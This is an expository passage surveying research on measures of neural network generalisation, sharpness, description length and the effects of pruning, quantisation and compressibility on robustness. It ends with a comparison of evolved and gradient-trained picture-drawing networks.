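An average can hide failures. The measure in the invented table is always right about the learning rate and always wrong about width, but its average of 0 could suggest that it is useless. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should make good predictions in every setting it is supposed to cover, so researchers should judge a measure by its worst result.

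The researchers compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect: learning rate, depth, width, number of training examples, or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs.

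Each measure predicted the wrong direction for all the seeds in at least one comparison. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the generalisation gap, although some bounds based on weight norms occasionally rose with more data. The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most of the depth comparisons. Width hardly affected generalisation, so only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

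This is a harsh standard, because one bad comparison among thousands gives a measure the worst possible score. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope, and they use the failures to find its limits. For example, when one PAC-Bayes measure was used to predict the effect of depth, nearly all the errors occurred on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

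The two studies disagree even about how well measures perform on average. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found none that predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, while Jiang and colleagues found several. Most of Jiang's networks used dropout and none of Dziugaite's did, so a measure's success may depend on details of training that have little to do with simplicity.

Later studies found similar problems. *Position* (2025) reports that small changes in training can reverse the trend in one of these measures, or increase its value by orders of magnitude while the test error stays flat. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested measures based on activations and gradients, using language model checkpoints (copies saved during training). A few correlations exceeded 0.5, but the same measure could have a strong positive correlation in one layer and a strong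 negative one in another. Some checkpoints that generalised well counted as simple and others as complex.

### Why flat solutions might be simple

Researchers were interested in sharpness long before Jiang's study because of an argument about description length. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hinton and Zemel, and later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, pointed out that weights at a flat minimum don't need to be precise, so they take fewer bits to write down.

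Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and an error of e in the weight raises the loss by e². If the loss may rise by 0.01, the weight can be off by 0.1, so ten evenly spaced values are enough, and specifying one of them takes 3.3 bits. If the same error raises the loss by 100e², the weight can be off by only 0.01, so 100 values are needed, and specifying one takes 6.6 bits.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most definitions of sharpness can't by themselves explain generalisation in ReLU networks. Suppose a network computes w₂·max(0, w₁x) and has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1. For positive w₁, its squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and compute the same function for every input. But adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.01 in the first case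 and to 1 in the second. More extreme rescaling can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions.

Another definition of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss is nearly as low as at the minimum. In the example, this region is a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which gets thinner but never ends and has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a region of infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so by this definition these minima are all equally flat.

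The objection is weaker against the original argument about bits. At (10, 0.1), w₂ has to be ten times as precise as at (1, 1), but w₁ can be ten times less precise. If both weights have the same fixed range, one takes about 3.3 more bits and the other about 3.3 fewer, so the total is unchanged. The steepest direction alone therefore doesn't determine the length of the whole description. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already argued that flatness gives a short description only if the minimum is about equally flat for each weight.

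One remedy is adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight is changed in proportion to its size. If both weights in the example rise by 10%, their product is 1.21 and the loss is 0.044, whether they started at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

Another approach is to consider sharpness and the weight norm together. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by ten leaves the function unchanged, but makes their norm ten times larger and the loss 100 times less curved in those weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that rescaling often lowers one measure while raising the other, so a joint measure is harder to manipulate. However, two joint measures in Jiang's study had controlled averages of only 0.360 and 0.398, which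 *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites as a sign of limited explanatory power.

### Sharpness in larger models

Adaptive sharpness had correlated well with generalisation on small image datasets. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on larger models. They found no strong correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error, nor even evidence that the flattest models generalise well.

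They first examined 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the measure. They also examined 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. Their errors on one set of misleading sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

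The third collection contained 72 versions of CLIP, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't predict which models did best on ImageNet itself, but the sharper models consistently did better on three datasets of images that differed from ImageNet's, including sketches and artistic renderings.

The learning rate probably explains much of this. In Andriushchenko's experiments, higher learning rates led to flatter solutions. When training starts from random weights, a high learning rate often improves generalisation, so flatness appears to help. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can destroy features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset and needs to work on sketches. Flatter solutions then tend to generalise worse OOD. The learning rate is a third factor, as in the invented table, but its effect on generalisation changes sign between the two situations.

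The weak results might have come from using transformers, from the larger datasets, or from measuring sharpness too far from a minimum. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and considered only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among convolutional networks that used the same methods for altering the training images, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those that altered the training images in the same way.

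They also give an example in which the best definition of flatness depends on the data. The model is linear, and each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, its average-case sharpness, the expected rise in loss under random changes, is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest absolute value. A model with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while one with (½, ½, ½, ½) has a sum of 2 and a maximum of ½, so the first is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. Average-case sharpness is therefore the better guide if only one input matters, and worst-case sharpness is better if all four matter equally.

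### Recent work on sharpness

Several newer papers find that flatness is an unreliable guide to generalisation. *Flatland* (2026) finds that reaching the lowest possible sharpness doesn't improve generalisation. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that for GPT-2 models trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) finds that weight decay and data augmentation often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation and robustness. In artificial tasks, a tighter boundary between two classes could raise sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly. A sharp minimum may therefore reflect a function that needs to change quickly rather than memorisation.

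Other work gives more support to the idea that flatness matters. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) studied relative flatness, another measure designed not to change under rescaling, in networks that grok. Training against flatness reliably delayed generalisation, which suggests that relative flatness may be necessary for it. But encouraging flatness didn't improve generalisation much. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new definition of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) reports that flatter minima improve diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and proves that flatness makes these models somewhat more robust to changes in the data.

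The best practical argument for flatness is the success of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat solutions and improves accuracy on many tasks. But SAM may help for other reasons. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found three cases. In the first, flatness guarantees generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and methods that minimise sharpness find bad ones. In the third, some of the flattest solutions also generalise badly, but the same methods still find solutions that generalise well.

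Low sharpness, as usually measured, is weak evidence that a network will generalise, and even weaker evidence that it will do so when conditions change. A refined definition might do better, but a high correlation on one collection of networks isn't enough to show that, since earlier measures also looked good until someone tested them on a different collection.

### Volume instead of curvature

Urdshals and colleagues return to the argument about bits but replace sharpness with the learning coefficient. In the two-weight example, the good settings lie in a valley along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Sharpness measures how steep the valley's sides are. The learning coefficient depends on how fast the volume of nearby good settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. It is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so rescaling doesn't change it. It also avoids the problem of infinite area because it involves only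 settings close to the trained one.

They prove a theorem about two-part codes. The sender describes the weights only closely enough to keep the extra loss within a tolerance ε, and the cost in bits is

log₂(volume of all settings / volume of good settings).

With n examples, the best tolerance ε is about 1/n. A looser tolerance adds too many bits when sending the data, and a tighter one specifies the weights more finely than is justified by n examples. Since the good volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, the number of bits needed to specify the weights grows as λ log₂ n, up to smaller terms.

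With n = 1 million examples, λ log₂ n is about 20 bits for an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², whose learning coefficient λ is 1, and 10 bits for w₁² alone, whose λ is ½. Going from a million examples to a trillion adds another 20 bits for the first loss and 10 for the second. Making the first loss 100 times steeper adds 6.6 bits, however many examples there are. The contribution from curvature is therefore fixed, so with enough data the learning coefficient determines most of the description length.

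The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true source exactly. It also describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and it is unclear how close real language models come to that limit.

Urdshals and colleagues then compared the learning coefficient with quantisation in the Pythia language models, which had 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each model's weights to a small number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. To estimate the learning coefficient, they used noisy gradient steps to move the weights around near their trained values and measured the average rise in loss. Over much of training, compressibility in bits and the estimated coefficient were almost linearly related, and straight lines accounted for at least 98% of the variation among the checkpoints included in the fits.

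This is less independent evidence than it seems, because both quantities generally rose with the length of training. Plotting the quantisation results against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. The estimates also depend on the settings of the sampling procedure, and nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues present the match partly as a check on the estimates.

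The experiment links two measures of complexity but doesn't test generalisation. Language models normally get better at predicting new text during training, so the more complex checkpoints were probably the better ones. Sumio Watanabe proved that the generalisation error is about λ/n, but his theorem applies to Bayesian learning, which averages the predictions of many weight settings, whereas ordinary training produces only one.

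### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues found higher correlations with the regret of the prequential code, which is the number of extra bits needed to send the labels block by block instead of with the finished network. They compared 540 networks on CIFAR-10, using three depths, three levels of weight decay, three batch sizes, four random seeds and five random subsets of 15,000 images. The linear correlation between regret and generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. Kendall's correlation for the regret was lower, at 0.68 and 0.69, which means that the network with the higher regret also had the larger gap in about 84% of pairs.

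On CIFAR-100 they trained 99 networks, varying the architecture, weight decay or dropout one at a time. The correlations were similarly strong, but the regret of three networks was negative, so it can't be a description length. These networks had hardly learned anything, getting less than a quarter of their training examples right.

The reported correlations pool networks with different settings, so they don't show whether the regret works equally well for each setting, such as weight decay or batch size. They therefore don't rule out a reversal like the one in the invented table.

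The theorem behind the measure concerns repeated training on the same images, but with other labels that the source could have produced for them. Some final weights would come up more often than others, and a code could give the common ones short descriptions. If training is deterministic, the average regret is at least the average length of the trained weights in this code. The proof assumes that the network gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone could infer from the images and the final weights. This assumption can fail if the network underfits or memorises very strongly, and nobody can check it directly for a real network.

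The code is also an unusual measure of simplicity. If a picture almost always determines its label, as in CIFAR-10, few other labels are plausible, so nearly any network that training produced would have a short description under this code.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on the test error, but it includes a term for the information needed to record which examples were in the training set. This term makes the limit useless, because the limit is then always 100%, however small the regret. Suppose there are two training examples and two test examples, and a network is wrong on two of the four. There are six ways to pick the training examples, so a random split has a one in six chance of putting both errors in the test set, which gives a test error of 100%. The added term is just large enough that the theorem can't exclude this case. The same is true for any number of examples.

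The correlations themselves have a simpler explanation, which is that each block of the prequential code is a small test on unseen examples. With Yang and colleagues' block sizes for CIFAR-10, a network trained on roughly 13,200 images predicts the last 1,800, and networks trained on more than half of the data predict nearly half of the images. Jiang and colleagues didn't allow their measures to use a validation set. The regret uses only training examples, but it uses most of them as validation examples before a network trains on them.

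The regret and the gap in loss also share a term, the final training loss. The regret per example is the average loss on these unseen blocks minus this term, and the gap is the test loss minus this term. Differences in the final training loss therefore change both quantities in the same direction.

The regret may still help predict performance without a separate test set. But a correlation of 0.92 is weak evidence that simplicity causes generalisation, because it is largely a correlation between generalisation from smaller training sets and generalisation from the full one. A more informative test would compare how well the regret and the loss on the last block alone predict the gap. If they predicted it equally well, description length would not be needed to interpret the result.

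## Tests of pruned, low-rank and quantised networks

Simplifying a network tests the effect of simplicity more directly than comparing networks that also differ in other ways. Engineers already simplify networks to save memory and computing time. Pruning sets some weights to zero, low-rank approximation replaces a weight matrix with one that has fewer linearly independent columns, and quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits.

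Image classifiers often keep nearly all of their test accuracy after losing most of their weights. But test accuracy is an average over ordinary images, so a compressed network might still do worse than the original on images with accidental noise or blur, unusual images, or images that someone has altered to cause an error.

### What pruned networks get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compressed a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Their pruning method gradually removes the smallest weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between runs. A class counts as affected in the table if the change in its accuracy differed significantly from the change in overall accuracy.

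| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |

The significance test has a false-positive rate of 5%, so about 50 classes would count as affected even if compression had no effect. The 58 classes for 16-bit weights are therefore hardly evidence of an effect, but the figures for heavy pruning clearly are. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain.

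Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning. This is true for networks of similar size, but the reverse is true for networks of equal accuracy. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit weights saves three-quarters of the memory, and pruning would have to remove at least three-quarters of the weights to save as much. The networks with 30% of their weights removed and those with fixed-point 8-bit weights both had 76.46% accuracy, but pruning affected 68 classes and quantisation affected 119.

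They also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, they found 5,136, about a tenth of the test set. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which got only 39.8% of a sample of them right, compared with 76.8% of all test images. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. About 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, also compared with 9% of the others.

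Pruning may not be responsible for all of these changes. Even 16-bit quantisation, which barely altered the accuracy, produced 2,019 such images. Many of them are probably near ties, where small differences between two groups of networks can change the most common answer.

Heavy pruning reduced accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones. At 90% pruning, the networks lost 5% of their original accuracy on clean images, 8% on images with altered brightness, and 40% on images with shot noise, the grain typical of photographs taken in poor light. They also lost more on ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that are especially hard for networks to classify, than on clean images. Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use much of their spare capacity for unusual examples.

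### Pruning methods that preserve robustness

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that the choice of pruning method causes the damage, not the loss of weights as such. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10, using five architectures and removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. They then tested the networks on 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and bad weather. The methods fall into three families:

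- Conventional methods either prune a finished network and train it a little more, or prune gradually during training, as Hooker and colleagues did. These networks became less robust to corruption, especially after heavy pruning.
- Rewinding methods train the network fully, remove some weights, go back to an earlier stage and train again, several times over. They moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.
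- Initialisation methods never train the weights at all. They start from a large random network and search for connections whose removal leaves an accurate classifier. These networks gained the most on corrupted images, though some were slightly less accurate on clean ones.

The differences between methods could be large. When Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns to the images and removed 80% of the weights, initialisation methods lowered the error rate by up to 50 percentage points for some patterns, while conventional pruning raised it by up to 10 points for others.

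The networks from initialisation methods also have very short descriptions for their size. The random weights can be regenerated from a seed, so the description only needs the seed and a list of which connections remain. When 95% of connections are removed, specifying the remaining ones takes at most about 0.29 bits per original connection. A short description is therefore compatible with robustness, at least to noise and blur.

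One network with 96% of its weights removed classified 91.24% of the corrupted images correctly, more than two percentage points better than a leading unpruned network trained with the same kind of image alterations. However, the pruned network had started out larger and had a different architecture. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019) had already reported that most of the sparse networks it tested handled noisy MNIST digits better than the best dense one.

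Diffenderfer and colleagues don't know why only some pruning methods help. Rewinding gives a network several full rounds of training, so some of its benefit may come from the extra training rather than from having fewer weights. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to harder tasks. Hooker and colleagues found that 90% pruning affected only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 637 of the 1,000 in ImageNet, so CIFAR-10 networks may have more spare capacity.

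### Learning rates, compressibility and shortcuts

More compressible networks can also rely less on shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on coloured digits. The colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images but did not help identify the digit in the test images. As they raised the learning rate, an 18-layer network's test accuracy rose from about 68% to about 92%.

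The network also became easier to prune. With between 10% and 90% of its filters removed, it kept on average about 77% of its test accuracy, up from about 25%. Other architectures and datasets showed the same pattern, although a fully connected network improved only from 73% to 76% on the coloured digits.

Their explanation concerns the few training images whose colour is misleading. Networks learn the colour first, whatever the learning rate. A high learning rate then makes the outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident, including about the images it gets wrong.

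In a two-class task with 1,000 training images, a network might classify by colour alone, even though the colour is misleading in 25 images. If the predicted class's logit is 1 higher than the other's, each wrong answer has a loss of 1.31 and each right one 0.31, so the 25 misleading images account for 10% of the total loss. If the gap is 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, and the 25 images account for 95% of the total. Training then concentrates on these images and pushes the network away from using colour. With a low learning rate, this effect is weaker, and the network can keep using colour and memorise the exceptions.

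In this account, a high learning rate reduces reliance on the shortcut, and compressibility plays no part. Another of their datasets, which extends Shah and colleagues' images of digits and photographs to ten classes, supports this reading. Only the photograph was a reliable clue. With one setting of a method that seeks flat solutions, networks kept 77% of their accuracy after pruning, but no setting of that method gave a test accuracy above 34.1%. With the same architecture, the best learning rate gave a test accuracy of 47.5%, although networks kept no more than 74% of their accuracy after pruning at any learning rate they tried. The most compressible networks were therefore not the ones that relied least on the shortcut. However, a high learning rate tended to harm OOD generalisation in the fine-tuned CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied.

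### Why a few strong directions help an attacker

Compressibility can make a network more vulnerable to deliberate attack. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) consider layers that are compressible because most of their weight lies in a few units or directions. Engineers can remove the other units, or replace the weight matrix with a low-rank one, with little effect on ordinary images, but the few units or directions that remain are very sensitive.

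Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the squares of its weights must add up to 2. Layer A passes both inputs on unchanged. Layer B multiplies the first input by 1.4 and the second by 0.2. Their matrices are

A = [1, 0; 0, 1] and B = [1.4, 0; 0, 0.2].

Both layers meet the condition, since 1.4² + 0.2² = 2. Layer B is much easier to compress, because replacing the 0.2 with zero removes only 2% of the sum of squares and leaves a matrix of rank 1.

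If an attacker moves the input by a distance of 0.1, the output of layer A moves by 0.1, whatever the direction. In layer B, the attacker can move the output by 0.14 by putting the whole change into the first input. If the change is instead random noise, with the same length but a random direction, the average squared change in the output is 0.01 for both layers. Concentrating the weights can therefore make a layer easier to attack without changing its response to noise.

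The effect can be much larger in real networks. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, putting all the weight into one direction can raise the largest multiplier from 1 to 10. Multipliers also compound across layers, so five layers like B, each passing its strong direction on to the next, multiply a change by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. However, a strong direction also amplifies any part of the image that lies along it, so an attack benefits only if it is amplified more than the image.

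### The robustness bound

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its independent directions. For layer B they are 1.4 and 0.2. Barsbey and colleagues limit the largest one for an h by h matrix in terms of how concentrated the values are:

largest singular value ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × F.

Here F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, k is the number of directions counted as dominant, and ε is the share of the sum of the singular values that lies outside those directions. The spread β is zero if the dominant singular values are all equal and approaches 1 as the smallest becomes tiny compared with the largest.

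For layer A, both directions are dominant, so k = 2, ε = 0 and β = 0. The limit is (√2/2) × √2 = 1, which equals the true value. For layer B, only the first direction is dominant, so k = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. The limit is 0.875 × √2 × √2 = 1.75, compared with a true value of 1.4.

Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a limit on how much the network can amplify a change. This would be far too pessimistic if the strong directions of one layer don't feed into those of the next, so the formula includes a correction for how well they line up. For a two-class ReLU network, the final result is

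loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + δ × Λ × c,

where δ is the size of the attack, Λ is the limit on amplification before the last layer, and c is the size of the last layer's weights.

An upper limit can't prove that compressible networks are vulnerable, because the true loss may be far below it. Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the largest singular value of a single layer. This limit is 1.39 for layer B, so a layer with this much concentration must have a sensitive direction. Later layers could still be insensitive to that direction, so experiments are needed to test whether the whole network is vulnerable.

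In one experiment, Barsbey and colleagues tested small networks that decided whether an MNIST digit was 5 or more. They varied the rank of the weight matrices and compared the bound with the rise in loss under attack. The correlation was 0.947, though the bound was about ten times too high. This is good evidence that the bound follows the effect of rank in such networks, but weaker evidence that it would correctly order networks by robustness when they differ in other ways, because any quantity that changes steadily with rank would also correlate strongly with the rise in loss.

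### Attacks on compressible networks

An ordinary test can miss the problem completely, as it did for a Swin Transformer, a kind of vision transformer. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned it to read house numbers, with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer units. They didn't remove any weights.

| Strength of the penalty | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
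| 0.001 | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

They found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks and in CLIP. In a small network whose total weight they held fixed, the attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions as the weights became more concentrated. An attacker doesn't need to see the weights to find these directions. On one image, an attack that could only query the network found a strong direction by trial and error in about 200 steps, while an attack that used the gradients took six.

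The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. It made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones were still easier to attack. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and then retrained only the last layer for CIFAR-10. Networks that were more compressible after the first stage were less robust after the second. Compressible networks were also vulnerable to universal attacks, in which one fixed change fools the network on many images. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones.

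Methods that make networks compressible can also have helpful side effects. A standard penalty on whole units also shrinks the weights, which slightly improved robustness at low strengths, but at higher strengths the harm from concentrating the weights outweighed this benefit. Raising the learning rate also improved robustness to attack at first, but the gain disappeared once the weights became concentrated in fewer units. A learning rate that protects a network against shortcuts might therefore be too high to protect it against attack.

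Among the adversarially trained networks that Barsbey and colleagues tested, none trained to be compressible was as accurate as the unpruned ordinary network, with or without attack. But as they removed more filters, the ordinary network lost accuracy and robustness much faster than the compressible one. Training for compressibility can therefore be the better option, even against attack, if most of the filters must be removed.

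Barsbey and colleagues also propose ways to reduce the damage. Removing the same fraction of filters from every layer can badly impair a layer that needs most of them, so they choose each layer's fraction so that the relative error is the same across layers. During training, they add a penalty that keeps the strongest filters similar in size, which lowers β in the bound. Both changes, and a penalty on the alignment between layers, helped pruned networks stay accurate and robust. They doubt that such remedies can remove the problem entirely, and recommend combining moderate pruning or low-rank approximation with other methods, such as quantisation.

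### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Having few weights may also prevent a network from fitting noisy data smoothly. About n weights can be enough to fit n noisy labels, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a smooth fit needs on the order of nd, where d is the number of values in each input. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million.

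The theorem measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives the law as

L ≳ ε√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of weights and ε is how far the training error falls below the level of the noise. Cutting the number of weights to a tenth raises this minimum by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

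The proof works by counting functions, like the proof of the description-length bound. It assumes that the inputs are isoperimetric, which roughly means that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by more than about L/√d. The probability that one fixed function of this kind fits random errors in n labels well enough is therefore at most about e^(−ndε²/L²). A model with p weights can produce roughly e^p distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For any of them to fit the errors, p must be at least about ndε²/L², and rearranging this gives the law. The same argument applies to networks with many weights but a short description, because there are few such networks.

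The theorem also assumes that the weights aren't extremely large and that the function changes smoothly with them. More importantly, it assumes that the labels are noisy and that the network fits some of the noise, so it gives little reason to expect harm from pruning a network that hasn't memorised noise. When these assumptions hold, the theorem implies that a network with far fewer than 154 million weights can't be smooth, but not that a network with 154 million will be.

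The number of weights required depends heavily on what is assumed about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that on the order of n weights may be enough without assuming isoperimetry. *Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions a result for any bounded data, that the minimum L grows as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 this factor is 1.004, which is practically no constraint. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* extends the original law to some data with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. Nobody has established that photographs meet any of these conditions.

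### Small networks under pruning and noise

Extra weights seem to help somewhat in very small networks. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer to tell a 4 from a 9. When a random patch of each digit was blanked out, the network with 24 hidden units had an F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, of 0.847, and the one with 64 had a score of 0.862. The larger network also did better at every level of random noise.

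Removing 95% of the weights after training hardly affected the scores on clean digits. But Kumar's noise tests compared unpruned networks of different sizes, so it is unclear whether a large network keeps the advantage after losing most of its weights.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained small networks to distinguish either 0 from 7, an easy task, or 7 from 9, a hard one. They then altered the weights without retraining. Pruning weights or adding random noise to them harmed the hard-task networks more. Replacing every weight with its sign (+1 or −1) reduced the hard-task networks to guessing, while the easy-task networks still did fairly well.

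This extreme form of quantisation gives a weight of 0.001 the same influence as a weight of 1. When Jankowski and colleagues pruned the smallest weights before quantising, the accuracy of the hard-task networks recovered abruptly. At some levels of pruning, the quantised networks were even more accurate than pruned networks that kept their original weight values.

They also applied these tests to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to find names in text. Its early layers were the most fragile, though removing their smallest weights could improve performance. The later layers worked just as well with only the signs of their weights.

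### Choosing a compression method

The safest way to compress a network depends on the inputs it will receive. For rare or unusual images, 8-bit quantisation is a better first choice than pruning that saves as much memory. Removing individual weights can leave robustness to noise and blur unchanged or even improve it, but the result depends heavily on the method, so engineers should test the pruned network on corrupted images. Concentrating the weights in a few units or directions is most dangerous when someone may attack the network, and neither clean accuracy nor tests with random noise would reliably reveal the danger. None of these experiments measured how quantisation affects resistance to attack.

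Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. If language models lose rare abilities first, as Hooker's networks did, compression could make a model worse at handling unusual harmful requests while its average scores stay the same. Safety tests on the original model would then be poor evidence about the compressed one, so developers should repeat them after compression.

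## Networks that behave alike but are built differently inside

Compressing a network changes its inner workings, but usually also changes some of its answers. A better way to see whether the mechanism itself matters is to compare networks that compute the same answers in different ways. For example, the running tally and the table of 1,024 answers from the first section agree on every string of ten binary digits, but only the tally works on strings of eleven.

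If two networks give the same output for every input they will ever receive, they generalise equally well, whatever their mechanisms. A tidy mechanism can help only on inputs where the networks disagree, or after someone changes the weights, for instance by training the network further.

### The same picture from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks of this kind. Half of them came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections, to produce the next 15. Nobody set a target. Visitors could continue from pictures that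 others had published, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. They rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers, without changing what it computes, and gave the second network the same layout with random starting weights. After 100,000 steps of training on all 65,536 pixels, the two skulls looked the same. They repeated this with a butterfly and an apple.

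In these networks, a unit's output depends only on the position of the pixel, so researchers can draw each unit as a picture, colouring pixels red where its output is low and blue where it is high. In the evolved skull network, the units' pictures became symmetrical early on, and different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, no unit before the output layer seemed to represent the two sides as mirror images, and many of the pictures had fine, irregular patterns.

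Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, such as separate calculations for the two sides of a symmetrical skull. It is entangled if features that should be independent affect each other. In the trained apple network, changing the size of the apple also changed the stem. The ideal is a unified, factored representation, which computes each thing once and keeps independent features separate.

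This difference could matter when a network's weights change. Suppose the brightness of a picture at horizontal position x is 3|x|. A unified network computes |x| and multiplies it by 3. A fractured one computes 3·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x), with a separate weight for each side. The outputs are identical, but changing a 3 to a 4 brightens both sides in the first network and only one side in the second.

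Now suppose both networks train on new examples from the right-hand side, where the brightness has become 4|x|. The unified network's output also changes on the left, while the fractured network's output there stays the same. Sharing a calculation helps only if the new conditions preserve the regularity. If the new picture is still symmetrical, the unified network is correct on the left without having seen any examples there, but if only the right side has changed, the fractured network is correct.

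### What changing the weights showed

Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the pictures. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The published examples show each network at its best, but Kumar and colleagues also released the full set.

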